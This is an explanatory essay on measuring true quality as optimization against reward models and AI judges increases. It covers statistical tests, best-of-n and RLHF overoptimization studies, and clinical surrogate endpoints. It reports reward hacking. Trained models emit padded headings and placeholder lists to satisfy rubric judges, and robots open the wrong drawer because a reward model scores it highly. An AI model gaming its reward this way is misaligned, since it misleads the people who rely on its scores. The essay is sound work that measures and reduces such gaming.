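Yair Heller found a case in which the original two-lines test gave false positives about 20 percent of the time because the noise was greater on one side than the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which allow for unequal noise. Testers with pass/fail labels need these too, since a bin with a 50 percent pass rate is noisier than one with 90 percent. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017) describes the correction, but Gelman adds that he doesn't really accept the hypothesis-testing framework behind the method. Someone who shares that view can still use the two slopes and their intervals as estimates.

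The test checks for only one change of direction, so it can miss a dip in the middle of the range if quality recovers afterwards. A fall confined to the top 1 percent of scores may also barely affect the slope of the second line. For best-of-64, comparing the top bin directly with the one below it is more useful.

### How many labels would settle it

The number of labels needed in each of two bins is roughly

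n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates, a is the cutoff for z and b depends on the power. For 80 percent power b is 0.84. If the true rates are 80 and 72 percent, a one-sided 5 percent test needs about 350 labels per bin. With a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, a rises from 1.645 to 2.24 and the test needs about 540. With the original 200 labels per bin, the tester had only a 59 percent chance of detecting a fall of 8 points, or 36 percent with the correction.

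To continue with the fewest new labels, the tester can treat the first 1,000 as the source of the suspicion and test it on new ones. This test makes only one comparison, so it needs 700 new labels, 350 in each of the top two bins. Relabeling all five bins with the correction would take 2,700. The tester has to analyze the new labels separately, because the old ones already contain the dip that prompted the test. Adding labels a few at a time and stopping as soon as p drops below 0.05 would also produce too many false alarms.

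Both figures assume a true fall of 8 points. A dip that attracts attention is often partly due to chance, so the true fall may be smaller. It's better to plan for the smallest fall that would change how people use the proxy. Detecting a fall from 78 to 74 percent takes about 1,400 labels per bin. If both bins came out at 80 percent with 350 new labels each, the tester could rule out a fall of more than about 5 points, but not a fall of 2.

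### Fixing the bins and counting the prompts

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the bins before seeing the labels. Romano and Wolf make the same assumption about their categories. If a tester instead tries ten ways of cutting the scores and reports the one with the clearest dip, false alarms become more likely. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 40 percent of the time. Different cuts of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it can be well above 5 percent.

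A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the write-up. The correction can matter even with many labels. In *evalci*, a software library for evaluating language models, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Comparing the models question by question might have made more of the gaps significant, but their individual answers weren't public.

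The calculations also assume that labels are independent, but labels for outputs from the same prompt aren't. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs for the same prompt.

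Suppose each bin in the example has four outputs from each of 50 prompts, with different prompts in each bin and a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the 200 labels carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The z for the last step shrinks from −1.9 to −1.4, and its uncorrected p rises from 0.03 to 0.09. The new test of the top two bins would need about 665 labels per bin instead of 350. The upward trend is still obvious, with a z of 5.6.

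Corrections on real tests can be larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors for Anthropic models tripled on a reading test after accounting for questions that shared a passage. The same kind of correction made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a set of math problems translated into several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

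When the same prompts appear in several bins, the correction can go the other way. A hard prompt lowers the pass rate in every bin where it appears, so part of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one bin's pass rate from another's. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question for the same reason. Resampling whole prompts handles both effects, as long as the tester recalculates every step of the curve for each resample and keeps the bin boundaries fixed.

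This works poorly with few prompts, however many outputs each one has. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5 percent actually have an error rate of 8 to 12 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard intervals fail for small sets of clustered questions, and favors a Bayesian model that includes the clusters explicitly. If the number of labels is fixed, one output from each of 200 prompts is therefore usually more informative than ten outputs from each of 20.

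## Measuring true quality as optimization against the proxy increases

A quality-by-score curve describes existing outputs. Selecting or training for high scores changes the mix of outputs, so a tester needs to know how good the outputs are at each strength of optimization.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Best-of-n only selects among a model's outputs, so the model itself doesn't change. A larger n means more pressure.

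In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of updates, the model may write very differently from how it did at the start.

KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the outputs. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. An unchanged model has a KL of 0, and a model that makes each of its outputs ten times as likely has a KL of log 10, or about 2.3. A tester can estimate the KL of a trained model by sampling outputs from it and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the new and old models.

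For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let u be an output's quantile, the share of outputs for the same prompt that score lower. An output at u wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of that is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among winners. Therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula gives a KL of 0.64 at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. It assumes that no two outputs tie, and it overstates the KL when they do. In the 1,000-output example, 3 percent of outputs share the top score, so the KL can't exceed log(1/0.03), or 3.5, however large n is.

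### The experiment with gold and proxy models

Most later work copies the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for the human raters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of these comparisons and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

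The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon it stops improving. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

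| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and an n of about 150. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 and falls to zero only at an n of about 24 million. An evaluator who stopped at n = 1,000 could easily mistake the start of the decline for a plateau.

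Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the other forms they tried fit worse.

Bigger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so quality peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

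Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Changes to a model that are unrelated to the score still add to the KL, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward during training to keep the model near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also tested a KL penalty, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

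Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they never make expected quality drop as the score rises.

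The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment measures how far each proxy departs from that model, but not any gap between the model and what people want.

### Computing the best-of-n curve from the bins

With best-of-n, a tester who has the quality-by-score curve doesn't need a separate experiment. If Q(u) is the average quality of outputs at quantile u, the average quality of the winners is

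V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

This is the average of the quality-by-score curve, weighted toward the highest scores. A bin that runs from quantile a to quantile b has weight bⁿ − aⁿ. In the 1,000-output example, outputs with a score of 3 run from quantile 0.78 to 0.97, so at n = 8 the winner has that score with probability 0.97⁸ − 0.78⁸, or 65 percent. The same calculation for all four scores gives the following results.

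| n | Winners with a score of 4 | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.77 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11% | 2.69 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 22% | 3.08 | 1.57 |
| 16 | 39% | 3.37 | 1.47 |
| 64 | 86% | 3.86 | 0.86 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 4.00 | 0.67 |

Quality peaks at n = 9, barely above its value at n = 8. By n = 256, the selected output is slightly worse than a random one, even though the average proxy score has risen throughout.

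If the quality-by-score curve never falls, the best-of-n curve never falls either, because a larger n only moves weight from lower quantiles to higher ones. Gui and colleagues also show that going from n to n + 1 draws changes quality by the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u). That weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether a 65th draw helps depends mostly on whether quality is rising around the 98th or 99th percentile.

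The guarantee requires ranking outputs within each prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same question. Suppose answers to hard questions score 3 or 4 and are correct 30 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. Answers to easy questions score 7 or 8 and are correct 90 and 80 percent of the time. If there are equal numbers of answers at each score, the share correct rises from 25 percent in a bin of the low scores to 85 percent in a bin of the high scores, even though the higher-scoring answer to each question is less likely to be correct.

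A tester can estimate the best-of-n curve for every n up to N from a pool of N labeled outputs per prompt. If no proxy scores are tied, the output ranked i-th from the bottom by proxy score is selected in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets of n, where C counts combinations. Averaging true quality with these fractions as weights is much less noisy than drawing a few sets at random. When n is close to N, though, the result for each prompt depends on a few top-scoring outputs, so the tester needs many prompts.

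The pool does not determine how the curve behaves when n exceeds the pool's size. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of the highest-scoring fraction δ of outputs can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of quality. For the top 0.1 percent of scores, this limit is 1 percent of the range at n = 10 and 63 percent at n = 1,000. In one of their simulations, with slightly heavy-tailed errors, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory shows it must eventually fall back to the average quality of a random output.

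### How many times the curve can turn

If a best-of-n curve turns at most once, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last shape is easy to overlook. Suppose quality is 0.5 for outputs below the median proxy score, 0.2 from there to the 99th percentile, and 1 above it. Average quality is then 0.36 at n = 1, 0.25 at n = 4 and 0.58 at n = 64. A tester who tried only small values of n would reject a proxy that works well at larger ones.

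But some curves turn more than once. Suppose quality is 0 below the median, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99th, and 1 above that. Then

V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Average quality under best-of-n selection rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and is 0.99 at n = 500. The curve turns at least twice, so a claim that there is at most one turning point needs a further condition on the quality-by-score curve. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than the quality-by-score curve, though it can have fewer. So if the quality-by-score curve has a single peak, the best-of-n curve has at most one.

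This affects how a tester looks for the best n. Treating n as continuous and differentiating V(n) gives the condition

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

which software can solve from a pool of scored and labeled outputs. In the last example the condition has two solutions, one at the peak near n = 3 and one at the low point near n = 25. A search that stopped at the first would settle for a quality of 0.63 and never discover that n = 500 gives 0.99. It's safer to calculate V(n) for every n the pool allows and look at the whole curve. The tester should then check the chosen n on labels that played no part in choosing it, because the highest point on a noisy curve tends to be overestimated.

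### Why quality falls among the highest scores

Normally distributed scores can still produce a fall if bad outputs have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes questions whose answers are either correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is larger than μ_w but σ_w is larger than σ_c, best-of-n helps at first and then does harm. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

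n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers average 1 point higher than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small error in the estimated standard deviations can therefore change whether n* is a practical concern. The formula also ignores how many answers are correct, and it gives an approximate crossover point instead of the best n.

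In the same example, the quality-by-score curve falls at high scores. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an answer that scores 1.8 has a 69 percent chance of being correct. The chance drops to 50 percent at a score of 3.5 and 12 percent at 5. Very few correct answers score that far above their average, and wrong answers reach such scores more often.

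Gui and colleagues simulated graded quality with errors that were largest for the worst outputs. Quality eventually fell in four of the six simulations. In the most extreme case, best-of-512 was worse than picking at random, and quality was 1.9 standard deviations below its peak. One of the failing proxies had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

The researchers looked for the same effect on real mathematics problems. A language model wrote 256 answers to every problem in two collections, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and collection showed a significant fall in accuracy up to n = 256. The researchers then hid the questions from the reward models. For one reward model on one collection, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 9. Accuracy among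 the top-scoring 1 percent of answers was 5.4 points above average with the question visible and 3.1 points below average with it hidden, so the binned curve turned down too.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to training

In theory, some of this reasoning carries over to reinforcement learning. Perfect training would find the model with the highest average score minus β times the KL, where β is now the size of the penalty. This model's probability for each output is the old probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. As with best-of-n, the change in an output's probability depends only on its score. If the quality-by-score curve never falls for any prompt, relaxing the penalty can't lower quality.

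Real training can favor some outputs over others with the same score, perhaps because they are easier to learn, but the binned curve shows only the average quality at each score. Training can also reach outputs that no test sample is likely to contain. If one output in a billion contains a trick that earns the top score, a tester with 10,000 labels will almost certainly miss it. Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, so a user of best-of-64 would see the trick about once in 16 million prompts. Training that reaches the trick step by step can put it in every answer, at a KL of log(10⁹), or about 21 nats.

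The tester therefore has to label outputs from the trained model itself. The tester saves copies of the model during training, has each copy answer the same prompts, and plots both gold-labeled quality and the proxy score against training steps. These tests need many labels. If quality is a pass rate, detecting a fall from 31 to 28 percent with 80 percent power takes about 2,850 independent labels per copy, although comparing the copies prompt by prompt reduces the number.

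### How far more preference data helps

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues confirmed this but found no clean formula for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows.

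They derive this from a model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term in this formula limits the gain that even a perfect judge could get by moving the model that far. At n = 64, for example, K is 3.17 and the limit is 2.52σ, while best-of-64 with a perfect proxy gains 2.34σ. The other term limits what can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average. Raising K far beyond log(pM) therefore adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. The bound doesn't describe how quality falls after that, and developers can't use it to choose n because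 nobody knows p for a real system.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) fit the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M, so the gain clearly grows much more slowly than M, the amount of data. A straight line in log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the difference was not significant. With realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit the smallest proxies slightly better than √(log M) did (an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n). For the larger proxies, with noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly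 better.

Formulas linear in log M and in √(log M) are hard to distinguish between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over that range (R² = 0.998). The choice would matter more for a developer planning to collect far more data. Going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add 1.11 times the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under the log M formula, but 0.85 times under the √(log M) formula.

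The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but the experiment used new responses throughout. The good fit is therefore an empirical finding that the proof doesn't fully explain. A developer could reach the peaks only by using gold labels to choose n.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the proxy k times, with the same total distance d split equally among the rounds, increases the gain by βd·log k compared with a single round, if α and β stay the same. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

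*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each round collected preferences on the latest model's outputs, retrained the proxy and trained the language model again. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, evidently because the fresh labels helped the proxy track quality as the model changed. Most methods improved little after the third round, however, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was also reliable, whereas models carried over from the previous round often did not recover from early overoptimization.

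### Training against an AI judge with a checklist

Many developers now train models using an AI judge and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each graded the model's answers to 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the rubrics.

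The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600. The reward on the training questions did not reflect these declines, averaging 98 percent for medicine and 95 percent for science between steps 400 and 600.

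One judge may score answers lower than another simply because it is stricter, so a gap between them isn't enough to show overoptimization. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, as Yang and colleagues point out. The stronger judge's errors could also change as the answers change, so they examined the answers too. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as being well organized but added little content. On science, every late answer hit the length limit. This supports the stronger judge's verdict, although the 3-point decline on medicine, measured from the highest of about 30 noisy averages, is less certain than the 21-point decline on science.

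Their remedy is to omit a random part of the rubric at each training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Omitting about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science. Quality still fell after its peak, by 16 points on science instead of 21. The medical peaks were almost identical with and without the method, at 31.5 and 31.2 percent, so a team with regular gold labels would have done about as well there by stopping near step 240. The method is most useful to a team that can't tell when quality has peaked. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

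### When success and a harmful failure rise together

Measured true quality can rise throughout training and still hide a problem if the definition of quality leaves something out. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against reward models that judge from camera images whether the robot followed its instructions. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 percent.

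Training a robot against a reward model called Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 points, but also raised its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. In a control experiment that based the reward on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A tester who plotted only success would have seen steady improvement under both rewards. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, training against Robometer produced no net improvement.

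The effect carried over to a physical robot. Over 120 trials, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for the original policy and 10.0 percent for the policies trained on the simulator's record.

Robometer's overall accuracy looked good beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time, but wrong-drawer failures were just 17 percent of all failures, so they hardly affected the total (0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85).

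Luo and colleagues explain the rise using the formula for perfect training, in which each output's probability grows with its score. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Wrong-drawer openings could therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes, because both replaced the low-scoring remaining failures.

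This suggests a test that needs only the untrained robot. The tester runs the robot a few hundred times, labels each outcome, and compares the average score of each type of harmful failure with that of the outcomes the failure could replace. This is a score-by-quality curve with outcomes grouped by type of failure instead of by grade.

The researchers tried the test on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. They predicted that training would increase decoy stacking in only one of three arrangements, where decoy stacking averaged 0.67 and correct stacking averaged 0.55. In that arrangement, decoy stacking rose from 20 to 69 percent. In the other two, it fell from 18 percent to zero, and the success rate reached 84 and 88 percent. The test's predictions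 were correct for all nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions before training.

Stopping early would only have limited the damage on the drawer task, because wrong-drawer failures increased with KL from the first checkpoint on. Changing the reward worked. After each attempt, the researchers used the simulator to return every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then received an average score of 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points with no significant rise in wrong-drawer failures. This repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. The test can use human labels, and it took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The test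 can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

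## How clinical trials test surrogate endpoints

A drug can improve a medical measurement without improving the outcome that the measurement stands for, much as training can raise a reward model's score without making the outputs better. Medical researchers still rely on such measurements because the outcomes can take years to appear. In trials of treatment for one type of early breast cancer, a fifth of the patients had a recurrence or died within about 6 years, but it took about 13 years for a fifth to die. Using recurrence or death as a surrogate endpoint for survival could therefore halve the length of a trial.

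*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes two tests of a surrogate. Patient-level association means that patients who do better on the surrogate also have better outcomes. Researchers can measure it in any group of patients, and it helps doctors make a prognosis. Trial-level association means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Regulators need this to judge a new drug by the surrogate alone. Measuring it takes several randomized trials, because each trial gives only one pair of effects.

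### Drugs that suppressed arrhythmia and raised deaths

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed arrhythmia (irregular heartbeat). According to *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014), patients with arrhythmia died of cardiac complications at almost four times the usual rate, so people believed that suppressing it would save lives.

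The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief in patients who had survived a heart attack. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra heartbeats were controlled to take either a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebos. The researchers stopped testing both drugs. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebos. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had controlled the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient compared.

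Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though improving the surrogate is good in itself. Suppose arrhythmia raises a patient's risk of death from 1 to 4 percent. On a placebo, arrhythmia persists in 90 percent of patients, so 3.7 percent die. A drug reduces that share to 20 percent, which alone would lower deaths to 1.6 percent. But the drug is also toxic and adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk, so 6.6 percent die. In both the placebo and drug groups, patients without arrhythmia still do better than patients with it, so the patient-level association doesn't reveal the drug's harm.

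CAST may not be a pure case of the paradox, because the extra deaths show that the drugs did harm but not whether suppressing the extra beats helped patients.

### Prentice's criteria

Four months before the first CAST results, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions:

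h(t | S, Z) = h(t | S)

h(t | S) ≠ h(t)

Here h is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The first condition requires that patients with the same surrogate history have the same death rate whichever treatment they received, so no treatment can affect survival except through the surrogate. The second requires that the surrogate provide some information about survival.

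For example, suppose tumors disappear in 20 percent of patients on an old drug and 60 percent on a new one. On either drug, 10 percent of the patients whose tumors disappear die, as do 30 percent of the others. The death rate falls from 26 percent to 18 percent with the new drug, and the difference in tumor response accounts for the whole drop. Now suppose the new drug also has a toxic effect that adds 3 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. Patients with the same tumor response then have different death rates on the two drugs, which violates the first condition, and the death rate falls only to 21 percent.

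A single trial can rarely confirm the first condition. With 500 patients on each drug, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 2.7 points, so researchers would usually miss it. As with dips, failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because patients whose tumors disappear on a weak drug may have had milder disease than those who needed a strong one.

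A treatment can also shift a surrogate without changing the outcome, because its effects cancel. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are equivalent to his definition of a surrogate only for binary endpoints. Moving patients between two surrogate levels with different death rates must change the number of deaths, but with three levels the changes can cancel. Suppose 30 percent of patients die at the low level, 10 percent at the medium level and 30 percent at the high level. A drug that changes the mix from half low and half medium to half medium and half high raises the average by a whole level, but deaths stay at 20 percent. Prentice excluded exact cancellation by assumption and thought this would usually be harmless, but the assumption is less safe when the curve relating the surrogate to the outcome might have a dip.

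Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of educational programs, but not in a trial of pills to prevent cancer. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large trial in which participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved without the expected drop in deaths from heart disease.

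### Comparing effects across trials

Later statisticians stopped trying to prove that a surrogate captures everything, and asked how well it predicts the results of trials. They take many trials, plot one point for each, and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error.

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line explains. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this approach the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

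In breast cancer, complete response to drugs given before surgery predicts how individual patients fare, but a treatment's effect on complete response poorly predicts its effect on event-free survival. A complete response means that no invasive cancer is left when the surgeon operates. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had recurrences, deaths and similar events at 0.44 times the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3 percent of the variation in their effects on event-free survival, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 25 percent.

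Critics objected that the 12 trials were too few, mixed different types of tumor, and compared very different treatments. The likely effects are also small relative to the error in measuring them. Suppose a new drug raises the share of complete responses from 20 to 30 percent, and a complete response cuts a patient's event rate to 0.44 of what it would have been. The average event rate then falls by only about 6 percent, while a trial with 300 events measures that rate ratio with a standard error of about 12 percent. So R² could be low even if eliminating the tumor helps patients, but the low value still means that the response rate in a new trial is a poor guide to whether patients will live longer without a recurrence.

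Buyse and colleagues disagree with researchers who argued that the patient-level association was enough to make complete response a surrogate, because the two levels can diverge for several reasons. One is a direct effect of the treatment, such as the toxicity in the examples above. Another is confounding. A slow-growing tumor may be easier to eliminate and less likely to return, so response and survival go together even if neither affects the other. The reason they consider most important is that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients without a complete response get more aggressive treatment after surgery, patients given a drug with a low response rate may survive as long as those given a better one. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

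Changes in later treatment can also weaken a surrogate that used to work. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers have used progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, in place of overall survival. When fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatments available after progression, the trial-level R² was 0.98 in 10 trials with 1,744 patients. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46. The 95 percent intervals, 0.88 to 1.00 and 0.24 to 0.68, don't overlap. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to the growing number of effective treatments after progression, which make survival depend less on the first drug. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways too.

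Some surrogates pass both tests. For the type of early breast cancer mentioned at the start, disease-free survival (the time until recurrence or death) had a patient-level correlation of 0.90 with overall survival. The trial-level R² was 0.85 in an analysis of eight trials that left out one outlying trial.

### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² doesn't tell a regulator how large an effect on the surrogate is large enough. The surrogate threshold effect does, and calculating it takes five steps:

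1. For each trial, subtract the placebo group's average change in the surrogate from the treated group's.
2. Calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome in the same trial. This is often the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is 0 for no effect and negative for a benefit.
3. Plot one point per trial and fit a line, giving more weight to the more precise trials.
4. Draw 95 percent prediction limits, which show where the result of a new trial would probably fall. They are wider than the interval around the line itself.
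5. Find the effect on the surrogate at which the upper limit crosses 0.

Suppose the surrogate is bone density, the line is log hazard ratio = −0.2 × gain in density (in percent), and the prediction limits are 0.4 above and below it. For a drug that raises density by 1 percent, the predicted hazard ratio for fractures is 0.82, but the upper limit is 1.22, so the drug might do harm. At 2 percent, the prediction is 0.67 and the upper limit is 1, so the surrogate threshold effect is 2 percent. At 4 percent, the prediction is 0.45 and the upper limit is 0.67.

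The threshold depends on the scatter as well as the slope. If the limits were twice as far from the line, the threshold would be 4 percent. In practice, the limits also widen toward the ends of the data and when there are few trials. A new trial's estimate of the effect on density also has some error, so a cautious regulator could require the lower end of that estimate's interval to exceed the threshold.

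### Bone density as a surrogate for fractures

People with osteoporosis have bones that break easily. A scan can measure their bone mineral density (BMD), and a drug can change it measurably within a year or two. Showing that a drug prevents fractures usually takes several thousand people and several years.

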